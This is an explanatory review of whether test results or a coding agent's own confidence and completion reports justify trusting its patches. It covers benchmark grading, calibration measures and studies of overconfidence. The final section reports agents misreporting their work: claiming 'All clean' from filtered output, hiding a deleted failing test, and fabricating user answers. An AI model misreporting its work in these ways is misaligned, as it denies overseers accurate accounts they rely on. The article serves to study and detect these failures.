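# Test results and self-report as grounds for confidence in a coding agent's work

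## What coding agents do, how tests judge them, and how confidence is measured

A coding agent is a language model that edits a code repository (the files that make up a software project) and runs commands in a loop until it declares the task done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. When the loop ends, the agent submits a patch (its code changes) and a completion report (its account of what it did and whether that worked). Whoever asked for the work then has to decide how much to trust it.

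Trust can rest on self-report or on the results of running the code, usually against tests. Self-report covers the completion report, the probability of success the model gives when asked (stated confidence), and a score computed from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens, or word fragments, of its own code (token confidence). Self-report is easy to obtain and nearly always available. Running the code takes more work because it requires an environment in which the software starts and a test oracle, the field's term for whatever decides what output counts as correct.

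### From an issue to a completion report

Django, a Python framework for building websites, once had a small bug in how it checked usernames. A valid username had to match a text pattern ending in `$`. In Python, `$` matches at the end of a text but also just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break. A user reported the problem in an issue, the ticket that open-source projects use for bugs and requests. The fix replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end, in the validators for ASCII and Unicode usernames. The bug later became a benchmark task, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the fix.

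*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles a request like this issue. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. For a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The loop ends when the model returns a final message, and control goes back to the user.

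For the Django bug, the agent would probably search for the username validators, read the file, and run a short script to confirm that they accept a name ending in a line break. Then it would edit two lines and run the script again, perhaps along with the project's existing tests. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes much the same sequence for a request to fix failing tests, with a second test run as the last step. The agent's final message might read, "I fixed both validators and all tests pass."

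Nothing in the loop guarantees that this sentence is true. The model generates it like the rest of its output, and the turn ends when it arrives. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude Code stops work on an ordinary request when the model judges that the task is complete or that it needs more context. Anthropic's *Best practices* therefore advises users to supply a check with a pass or fail result, and to have the agent show the command and its output instead of asserting success. A completion report can mix both grounds for trust. The claim "all tests pass" is self-report, while the harness's record of the test run is evidence from execution, even if the user reads about it in the same message.

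### Where a confidence signal can come from

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ask a second agent, built on the same model, to estimate the probability that the first agent succeeds at its task, given the information available at the time. They do this before, during and after the work. Before the work, the second agent has the issue and read-only access to the repository. During the work, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the first agent's steps, it also sees everything the first agent has done so far. Afterwards, it sees the issue and the finished patch, which has already been applied to the repository. In one variant of this last check, the prompt tells the second agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The second agent has read-only access throughout to keep it from seeing test results, so even its final estimate comes from reading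 the patch, not running it.

Token confidence is calculated from the model's probabilities, so measuring it requires access to them but no extra question to the model. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, distinguish scores taken before the model has written any code from scores taken while it writes. The early scores may reflect a vague or difficult request, but they cannot reflect a mistake in code that has not been written. The later scores are more closely tied to the program, but they still do not measure correctness, because a token's probability applies to one choice in the text and correctness depends on how the whole program behaves. In the Django case, a model could write `$` with near certainty because so many text patterns end that way, and the validator would still accept the line break.

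Rathnasuriya and Yang list two further signals that do not require running the code. One is disagreement among several programs sampled for the same request, and the other is an assessment by a separate model acting as judge.

Once there is code to run, running it can provide evidence of whether it works. While working, the agent can run tests already in the repository or tests it writes to check its own work. Afterward, people can run tests the agent never saw.

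### How tests grade a patch

A unit test is a few lines of code that call one piece of a program with a chosen input and compare the result with an expected one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) shows a short example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A function named `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The test calls `kernS` on that text and fails if the function crashes or returns anything other than the corresponding algebraic expression.

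Most research on coding agents grades patches in a way that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, introduced. They collected merged pull requests, which are changes that a project's maintainers had accepted, from 12 Python projects. They kept those that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests, and split each one into a test patch and a reference solution. Then they ran the affected test files twice, first with only the test patch in place and then with the reference solution added. Two groups of tests matter for grading:

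- Fail-to-pass tests fail before the reference solution and pass after it. They show whether a patch deals with the issue. Every task has at least one.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both times. They show whether a patch has broken something that used to work. The median task has 51 tests for this purpose.

For the username bug, a fail-to-pass test would submit a name ending in a line break and expect the validator to reject it. A pass-to-pass test would submit an ordinary name and expect the validator to accept it. If an agent changed the validator to reject every username, the code would pass the first test and fail the second.

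The agent receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix. Any tests already there are visible tests, which the agent can read and run. The new tests from the pull request are hidden tests, which the graders add only after the agent has finished. To grade the work, Jimenez and colleagues reset the repository to its state before the fix, install the software, apply the test patch, apply the agent's patch and run the test files, in that order. If the agent's patch does not apply, even after an automatic attempt to repair its format, it scores zero. Otherwise a script reads each test's status from the log and counts any missing test as a failure.

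A task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test passes, so a patch that passes 51 of 52 tests scores the same as an empty one. The resolve rate is the percentage of attempts that resolve their task.

The 2,294 original tasks are mostly small, with reference solutions that average 32.8 changed lines in 1.7 files. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) apply the same grading to larger tasks, with averages of 107.4 lines and 4.1 files. They also rewrote the task descriptions to state the requirements that the tests enforce and, where relevant, the function names that the tests call. They ran the reference tests several times to exclude flaky ones, whose results change from run to run, and had people remove tests that were irrelevant or too broad. Kaddour and colleagues draw their 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro.

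### Passing the tests and being correct

If the agent repairs only the ASCII validator and the hidden tests exercise only that one, the benchmark records the task as resolved even though Unicode usernames can still end in a line break. This is a false pass, a wrong patch that passes the tests. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) points out that a patch can also pass while introducing a new bug that no test covers, and that the grading runs only the test files that the original pull request touched, not the project's whole suite. Correct patches also sometimes fail because a test requires a detail that the issue never mentioned, such as the exact wording of a warning. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports both overly weak and overly strict tests in SWE-Bench Pro.

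This complicates the measurement of confidence, because most studies define success as passing the hidden tests. Suppose 35 of 100 patches pass, five of those are incorrect, and the tests reject no correct patches. A forecast of 35% then matches the pass rate exactly but is five points too high for correctness, because only 30 patches are correct. How well a forecast matches test results is therefore a reliable measure of its accuracy only if the tests are reliable. The examples below assume the tests make no errors, so "right" means actually correct.

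### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a model that assigns an outcome a probability of 0.3. If the model is calibrated, the outcome should occur in 30% of such cases. Discrimination is a separate property that measures how well a score ranks correct patches above incorrect ones.

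If 35 of 100 patches are right, a predictor that scores every patch at 35% is perfectly calibrated, because 35% of the patches with that score are right. But it is useless for deciding which patches to merge, because it gives them all the same score.

The most common measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) computes it by dividing the predictions into ten bins according to their value. For each bin one takes the gap between the average prediction and the fraction of cases that turned out positive, and then averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

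ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |observed fraction right − average prediction|

Zero is the best possible value. A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with confidence on one axis and observed accuracy on the other, so a calibrated predictor falls on the diagonal. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) prefers to call the number "estimated calibration error" because it is computed from a finite sample. With 100 patches spread over ten bins, a bin might hold ten. If the true success rate in that bin is 50%, the observed fraction will typically miss it by about 16 percentage points by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated predictor will show some error.

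The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for a right patch and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. If a patch has a true chance q of being right and the forecast is p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The second term is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the honest probability. The first term remains even then, so a Brier score can't be interpreted without the base rate, the overall share of patches that are right. A forecaster who always gives the base rate scores 0.228 when 35% of patches are right and 0.09 when 10% are, despite knowing no more about individual patches in the second case.

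For discrimination the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of right patches accepted against the share of wrong patches accepted, as the threshold for acceptance moves from strict to lenient. The area under it has a simpler meaning. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right patch scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

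AUROC = (pairs in which the right patch scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong patch

A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. With 35 right patches and 65 wrong ones, there are 2,275 pairs to compare. The table shows the three measures for four invented predictors, with ECE calculated using ten bins of equal width.

| Forecasts for 100 patches, 35 of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
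|---|---|---|---|
| 35% for every patch | 0 | 0.228 | 0.5 |
| 75% for every patch | 0.400 | 0.388 | 0.5 |
| 60% for 50 patches (30 right), 10% for the other 50 (5 right) | 0 | 0.165 | 0.775 |
| 90% for each right patch, 80% for each wrong one | 0.555 | 0.420 | 1 |

The last predictor has the worst ECE and Brier score in the table, yet it separates right from wrong perfectly. Someone who compared its forecasts with known outcomes could learn to read 90% as "right" and 80% as "wrong". This kind of relabelling, called recalibration, can correct the probabilities, but it doesn't help tell apart the patches in the first two rows because those forecasts don't rank them. The last row also shows how much ECE depends on the choice of bins. With five bins instead of ten, the same 80% and 90% forecasts fall into one bin and the ECE drops from 0.555 to 0.485.

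### Odds and likelihood ratios

These measures describe a signal over many patches. Someone with one patch in front of them wants to know how far a particular piece of evidence should move their opinion, and Bayes' rule answers that most simply in terms of odds. Odds are the probability that the patch is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, so 35% corresponds to odds of 35 to 65. The rule is:

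odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is when the patch is right than when it is wrong. Suppose 35 of every 100 patches are right, and a test suite passes 80% of right patches and 20% of wrong ones. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 20 = 4, which raises the odds that the patch is right from 35:65 to 140:65, or a probability of 68%. Counting gives the same answer, since 28 of the 35 right patches and 13 of the 65 wrong ones pass, so 28 of the 41 passing patches are right. A failure has a ratio of 20 ÷ 80, or one quarter, which lowers the probability from 35% to 12%.

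Self-report can also be measured by its likelihood ratio. If an agent announces success after every task, the announcement is equally probable for right and wrong patches, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that a patch is right stays at 35%, however confident the wording. The third predictor in the table is more informative. It assigns 60% to 30 of the 35 right patches and 20 of the 65 wrong ones, a ratio of about 2.8, which raises the probability from 35% to 60%, matching the predictor's stated figure. On a harder project where only 10% of patches are right, the ratio would be the same if the predictor still assigned 60% to the same shares of right and wrong patches. But a patch rated at 60% would then have only about a 24% chance of being right, so the stated probability would be badly miscalibrated. As long as those shares stay the same, a likelihood ratio can therefore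 carry over to work of a different difficulty, but a stated probability can't.

Likelihood ratios from several pieces of evidence multiply, but each must take account of the evidence already counted. If the suite above gives the same result every time, every patch that passed the first run will pass the second, right or wrong. The second pass therefore has a ratio of 1, and the two passes together do not yield a ratio of 16. Agent-written tests can have a milder form of the same problem. If the agent has misread the issue, its patch and its test may contain the same mistake, and the wrong patch will then pass that test about as easily as a right patch passes a sound test.

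## Confidence that the model states or that its token probabilities show

Stated confidence and token confidence both rate a coding agent's work numerically, but they measure different things. Researchers have compared each with the results of hidden tests.

### What each number measures

Stated confidence is the model's answer to a question about the work. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, use a typical form of the question. After the model has written some code, they ask it in a separate request how probable it is that the code is correct, and it replies with a number between 0 and 1 and a short reason. The model is judging the whole program, so it can draw on anything in its context, including the issue, the patch and any error messages. But the number is generated text, like a completion report, and *An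 Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that it may reflect learned rhetoric and not internal uncertainty.

For token confidence, let p₁ to p_T be the probabilities that the model gave to the T tokens it wrote. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, compare several ways of combining them, including these:

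- Average token probability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) ÷ T
- Normalized sequence likelihood = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)
- Minimum token probability = the smallest of p₁ to p_T

If 99 tokens in a 100-token patch have a probability of 0.99 and one has a probability of 0.3, the average is 0.983, the normalized likelihood is 0.978, and the minimum is 0.3. The first two scores stay high even if the bug is in that one token. Lin and colleagues argue that this is common when a model revises existing code, because most tokens are trivial and a few edits decide whether the revision works. The minimum gave the best calibration of the five scores they compared, across three kinds of code revision and 14 models.

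Token confidence measures how predictable the text was to the model, whichever formula one picks. A low probability may reflect a harmless choice. If `result` and `output` are equally good names for a variable, neither can have a probability above 0.5. A common mistake, such as the `$` in Django's username check, can have a high probability.

### Stated and actual success on 100 repository tasks

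Kaddour and colleagues collected their second-agent estimates for GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on the same 100 tasks. The table gives the average estimate and the AUROC, with its 95% confidence interval where the paper reports one.

| Model and actual success rate | Before the run | After the run | After the run, with a prompt to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | 70%; 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 73%; 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 61%; 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
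| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | 99%; 0.53 | 77%; 0.51 | 62%; 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | 64%; 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 61%; 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 47%; 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

The average estimate made after the run exceeded the actual success rate by 38 percentage points for GPT, 55 for Gemini and 34 for Claude. Most of the large errors were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%. Faulty grading tests could explain part of the gap, but they could explain all of it only if they had rejected correct patches in about a third of all attempts or more.

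The scores also ranked patches poorly. With the ordinary review prompt, a successful patch scored higher than a failed one in only 51% to 58% of pairs, and every reported interval for that prompt includes 50%, the rate expected by chance. The intervals are wide because the 100 tasks produced few successes, only 22 for Gemini. The results therefore don't rule out a modest signal, but they give little reason to rely on one.

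The Brier scores put the two problems together. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, compare a Brier score with the score of a forecaster who gives the base rate every time:

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score ÷ (base rate × (1 − base rate))

When GPT reviewed its patch after the run, its estimates had a Brier score of 0.40. A constant forecast of 35%, the agent's usual success rate, would have scored 0.228, which is better because lower Brier scores are more accurate. GPT's skill score is therefore about −0.76, where any score above zero beats the constant forecast. Every method that Kaddour and colleagues tried has a negative skill score for every model.

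Kaddour and colleagues call the estimate made after the first agent's run "post-execution", but the read-only reviewer that made it saw no test results. The estimate's AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58 reflects what a model gains from reading a finished patch, and doesn't show how much a test result would have improved the estimate.

Reading the patch may have made the estimates worse. In all three models, the estimates made beforehand, from the issue and the untouched repository, had a higher AUROC, although none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. One task asked for a new dark-mode option in the web browser qutebrowser. The agent that had not seen the patch gave a 45% chance of success, because the fix required the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the underlying browser engine. The agent that saw the patch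 gave 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

Outside agent work, by contrast, a model's confidence tends to predict correctness better after it answers a question than before. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a modest improvement, largest in mathematics. The difference from agent work may arise because working through a short problem can expose a difficulty, whereas a patch that depends on the name of a setting in another program looks the same whether the name is right or wrong.

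Kaddour and colleagues checked whether the models favoured their own work. On a sample of 25 patches, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets, so a preference for their own work can't be the main cause of the overconfidence. Agreement between models didn't make their predictions reliable either. Before the run, all three models' estimates fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

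### Predictions before a task

A forecast made before the work starts could let a user skip an attempt that is likely to fail. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their chance of success on each of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a set of short Python problems. They switched off the models' hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the problem before giving its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how hard they would find them.

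Their second experiment tested the model's forecasts by offering it nine BigCodeBench tasks, one at a time, which it could accept or decline. Each accepted task paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. After each accepted task, the model learned whether it had succeeded, and that record stayed in its context.

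All the models continued to predict success more than half the time, even after seeing a record of repeated failures. Some still changed their decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came to accept about half the offers, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. The gains came mainly from declining more work, because the models became only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were close to rational given their stated probabilities. This suggests that the stated probabilities affect what the models do, and that the bad decisions came from those probabilities being too high.

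### Estimates during the run

Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell about equally in good and bad runs, so a user could not rely on the drop to decide when to stop a run early or call in a person. Between 25% and 75% of the way through, the average estimate dropped from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. Throughout, the averages for runs that would succeed and runs that would fail stayed within five points of each other. Claude's estimates fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points).

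| AUROC during the run | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

An improvement in calibration can be misleading. GPT's expected calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.19 over the run, but only because its average estimate moved closer to the base rate of 35%. Its ability to rank successes above failures stayed near chance. Gemini's AUROC did improve, but with only 22 successes, the improvement could easily be luck.

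Barkan and colleagues ran a similar test in which the working model assessed itself. Ten OpenAI and Claude models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of repository tasks screened by people, and gave a new confidence estimate after every tool call. Unlike the read-only reviewers, who saw only a finished patch, these models could see the output of their own commands. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, and more overconfident. Their AUROC rose at first because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve. It then fell below its starting value as their confidence on the tasks they would fail slowly caught up. Most OpenAI models improved modestly during the run. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC for the estimate they gave after submission than for their first one.

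Claude models' confidence fell in one study and rose in the other, but the studies used different models, tasks and questions. Kaddour and colleagues had an outside reviewer look for signs of confusion in a partial run, while Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work whether it would succeed. Whether confidence rises or falls may depend more on the question asked than on the state of the code.

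*Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of long-running agents across 15 combinations of models and benchmarks, suggests why early confidence estimates predict so little. Agents often change their approach, and their stated confidence becomes substantially more predictive only after the last change. An estimate made halfway through may concern an approach that the agent is about to drop.

### A prompt to look for bugs

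When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to find problems before giving its estimate, overconfidence fell in all three models. The expected calibration error dropped from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The review also cost more than twice as much, at $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

Such a drop can come about in two ways. The prompt may lower every estimate by a similar amount, which improves calibration whenever the estimates were too high to begin with. Or it may lower the estimates for wrong patches more than those for right ones, which would mean that the agent had found real faults. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared the average reduction for patches that passed with the reduction for patches that failed:

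| Model | Reduction for passing patches | Reduction for failing patches | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 to 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 to 0.64 |

For GPT, the prompt only shifted the estimates down. Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from past estimates to known outcomes, corrected the ordinary estimates far better, with a calibration error of 0.01. But Gros and Devanbu point out that rescaling a score with little signal can push every forecast towards the base rate, so the low error doesn't show that the rescaled estimates are informative.

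For Gemini and Claude, the prompt seems to have added some signal, though neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). One case shows how it could. A patch for the library catalogue Open Library added an identifier to the list of fields the software fetches. The ordinary reviewer found this plausible and gave 85%. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, noticed that a later function would still leave the field out of the response, and gave 25%; the patch did fail. A test that requested the record and looked for the field would have shown whether it was missing, without anyone having to trace the code.

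### Token confidence in passing and failing programs

None of these agent studies measured token confidence. Rathnasuriya and Yang measured it for single programs, using four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenCoder. They computed 17 scores from the generated code, or from several samples of it, and six from the prompt alone. They then measured how well each score identified the programs that failed the tests in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems.

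For each pairing of a model with a problem set, the best of the 17 scores had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696. This range is optimistic because the best score was chosen after the results were known, and different scores were best for different pairings. Choosing normalized sequence likelihood in advance would have given worse results, since perplexity, which ranks programs in the same order, had AUROCs from 0.517 to 0.670. The six early scores mostly had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.62, and the highest was 0.70.

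The ranking is weak because passing and failing programs have nearly the same average token probability. On HumanEval+, CodeLlama's programs averaged 0.962 when they passed and 0.956 when they failed. The difference is statistically significant, but only about half as large as the typical spread within each group. OpenCoder's averages on MBPP+ were 0.924 and 0.922. Looking only at the least probable 10% of tokens, where one might expect a bug to show up, widened some gaps, but the groups still overlapped. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, gave much the same result.

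On BigCodeBench, where the tasks are harder and use more libraries, the relation reversed for two of the models. CodeLlama's failing programs had an average token probability of 0.956, against 0.943 for its passing ones, and Qwen2.5-Coder's had 0.920 against 0.897. None of the 285 CodeLlama programs in the top 25% by confidence passed, although 6.5% of all its programs did. On MBPP+, accepting only the most confident tenth of CodeLlama's programs raised the share that were correct from 46% to 66%, but the same rule brought no improvement for OpenCoder. A threshold that works for one model and one kind of task therefore can't be assumed to work for another.

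Rathnasuriya and Yang also prompted the models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know", which carried no penalty. The models tended to write code anyway. In one case, OpenCoder was asked to check whether a number is the difference of two squares and wrote a check for the sum of two squares.

The figures come from small models writing one function at a time, with no tools or chance to revise, and may not hold for a large model in an agent loop. Some commercial providers don't offer the token probabilities needed to check this.

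### Confidence that code is secure

A program can pass its functional tests and still be open to attack, so a model's own judgement might help with security where those tests don't. Siddiq and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next write 36,000 programs for 100 security-sensitive Python tasks. They counted a program as secure only if it passed its functional tests and withstood an attempted exploit. By that standard, 12% to 15% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were secure, 16% to 17% of Gemini's and 5% to 7% of Qwen's.

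The study's main measure of danger is the false trust rate, the share of all programs that were insecure but received a confidence of at least 0.8. With stated confidence, the rate was 34% for GPT-4o-mini, 18% for Gemini and 38% for Qwen. With token confidence, available for the first two models, it was about 84% and 83%. Almost every insecure program these two models wrote received a token confidence of at least 0.8, so a threshold at that level would have stopped very few of them.

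Part of the overconfidence in the stated figures comes from a mismatch between the question and the grading. The prompt told the model to assume that the code passed its functional tests and then asked whether it was secure, but the grading counted broken code as insecure. A model could therefore answer the question correctly and still look overconfident. When the researchers removed this mismatch by keeping only programs that had passed the functional tests, the calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.25 to 0.15 for Gemini and from 0.41 to 0.29 for Qwen. The remaining error is large, and the filter discarded between 46% and 86% of the programs.

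The models did worse at judging whether the code worked at all. The reported gaps imply that all three models stated an average confidence of roughly 91% to 97%, while the code passed its functional tests 36% of the time for GPT-4o-mini, 54% for Gemini and 14% for Qwen. Siddiq and colleagues suggest that many functional failures depend on things that aren't visible in the text, such as a missing import or the way a framework starts up, whereas an unsafe function call is. If so, stated confidence is least reliable for the failures that running the code is most useful for detecting.

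On 125 tasks in real C, Java, PHP and Python repositories, the false trust rates rose to between 70% and 83%. Much of the increase came from patches that didn't build, which the study counted as insecure whatever their content. Failed builds account for 82% of the rise in calibration error for GPT-4o-mini, 58% for Gemini and 45% for Qwen. Among the patches that did build, the calibration error was still about 0.5 for each model. Whether a patch builds is one of the easiest things to check, but the models' stated confidence largely failed to reflect it.

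### Newer and larger models

Most of these results come from small models or from models that newer ones have overtaken. Evidence that more capable models judge their own work better is mixed. In the BigCodeBench experiment by Barkan and colleagues, more capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to rank tasks better, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. On repository tasks, the reasoning models did no better than the others.

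*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, with two 9-billion-parameter models as command-line agents. Each model forecast its success from the task description alone. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 points on the easier of two benchmarks and 15 on the harder one, while the small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models.

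But GLM-5.2 also succeeded far more often there, in 73% of attempts. A constant forecast of 73% would have had a Brier score of about 0.20, slightly better than the model's own forecasts. One task in the study shows how a higher success rate can make the same forecast more accurate. Both GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B put their chance of success at 88% on a task involving a web connection with login tokens. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, close to its forecast, and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

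*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the median stated confidence on multiple-choice questions was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every combination of model and task. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards that level. If the same holds for coding agents, a model that always states 85% confidence will look badly overconfident when it solves 35% of its tasks and perfectly calibrated when it solves 85%. Its AUROC will be 0.5 in both cases.

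Training after the initial phase can also raise a model's confidence without making it better at telling its failing programs from its passing ones. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared two models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The average token probability of OpenCoder's failing programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92, with no clear change in how well it separated them from passing ones. DeepSeek-Coder also became more confident in its failures, but it got better at separating them from passing programs, with its AUROC rising from 0.44 to 0.57. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models' descriptions of themselves consistent with their behaviour, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can worsen calibration further. Since reinforcement learning is now a standard way to train coding agents, newer models won't necessarily be better calibrated.

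Outside coding, some 2026 models are close to calibrated. On the multiple-choice questions in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence closely followed its accuracy, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's had almost no relation to it. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points, but that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was off by 0.1. However, both tests use short questions with one answer each, while a patch can fail for reasons that rereading it won't reveal.

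Results are less encouraging for longer tasks, even late in the year. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), published in November, tested eight models as agents that act in an environment and assess their own progress. Their judgements after the task were more accurate than their forecasts before it, but their confidence also rose, and all eight still generally overestimated how much they had completed. The calibration error after the task ranged from 9% to 35%. For coding agents, the latest model tested in the studies discussed here is GLM-5.2, and its results include no AUROC. These studies do not measure whether the strongest models of late 2026 can rank their own correct patches above their wrong ones without running them.

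## Reports of finished work compared with the record

Unlike a stated probability, a completion report makes claims that a reader can often check against the harness's log of commands and their output. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares reports with logs for sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions that developers agreed to share.

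Few users read the whole log, and the report leaves most of it out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared reports with logs in 5,851 real sessions and found that the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A reader with only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the log. Neither figure depended on whether a person later had to correct the work, so the amount a report covers doesn't indicate whether the work is sound.

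### What a report can get wrong

A completion report can be wrong about what the agent did, what a check showed, or what the check implies. Yang and colleagues collected cases of all three.

In one session, the agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places. For one of them, a chart button, it had imported the tooltip's code but never attached the tooltip. The report was wrong about what the agent had done, and reading the changed file is enough to find the error.

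Another agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting, and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". This left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and the agent reported "All clean." But Biome can print the "Checked" line alongside error messages, and a later check found a formatting error. The agent misreported what the check showed, and a reader would need the unfiltered output to notice.

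A reader can go through the full log and still miss the third kind of mistake. An agent was repairing a plugin that hung on startup. It tested the plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the program the plugin belongs to, and startup took 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally, but it hung again on the user's next attempt. The test result was genuine, but the test did not cover startup with the real program, and only a new test could show whether that worked.

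### Error, unsupported claim and deception

A claim is an error if it is false. It is unsupported if the agent's evidence does not establish it, even if it later turns out to be true. It is deceptive only if the agent is trying to make the user believe something that the agent has judged to be false or baseless.

Logs can often show that an agent's report contains errors or unsupported claims. Yang and colleagues count both as unfaithful, and note that a gap in support "does not by itself establish factual falsity". Deception is much harder to establish, because commands and outputs do not reveal what the agent was trying to achieve. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines overclaiming without reference to intent, as reporting work that the agent's own log shows it did not do.

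Some logs include the model's written reasoning, which can provide stronger evidence of deception. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a Transluce study, describes an agent that had to convert a set of tests. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but in its report it left this out and wrote "Integration Tests Converted" with a tick. The agent clearly had the missing fact available, but that doesn't prove it meant to mislead. It had also written in its reasoning that most of the core functionality was intact, so it may have judged the deletion too minor to mention.

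Even when an agent invents a claim, it can be unclear whether it lied deliberately. In another of Zhang's cases, an agent asked a user sixteen questions through a broken tool, which returned an empty answer each time. The agent then wrote a file of decisions that the user had supposedly made. This was fabrication, because no output could have been misread as those answers. But after each empty reply, the agent's reasoning also stated that the user had chosen a particular option. It is hard to call the report a deliberate lie when the same falsehood was already in the agent's reasoning.

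Whether a false claim was deliberate makes little difference to a decision about one patch, because the claim is false either way. It matters more for how far to trust the agent's other claims. An agent that misleads on purpose could make its false claims mainly about things that are hard to check, so spot checks of the easy ones would give false reassurance.

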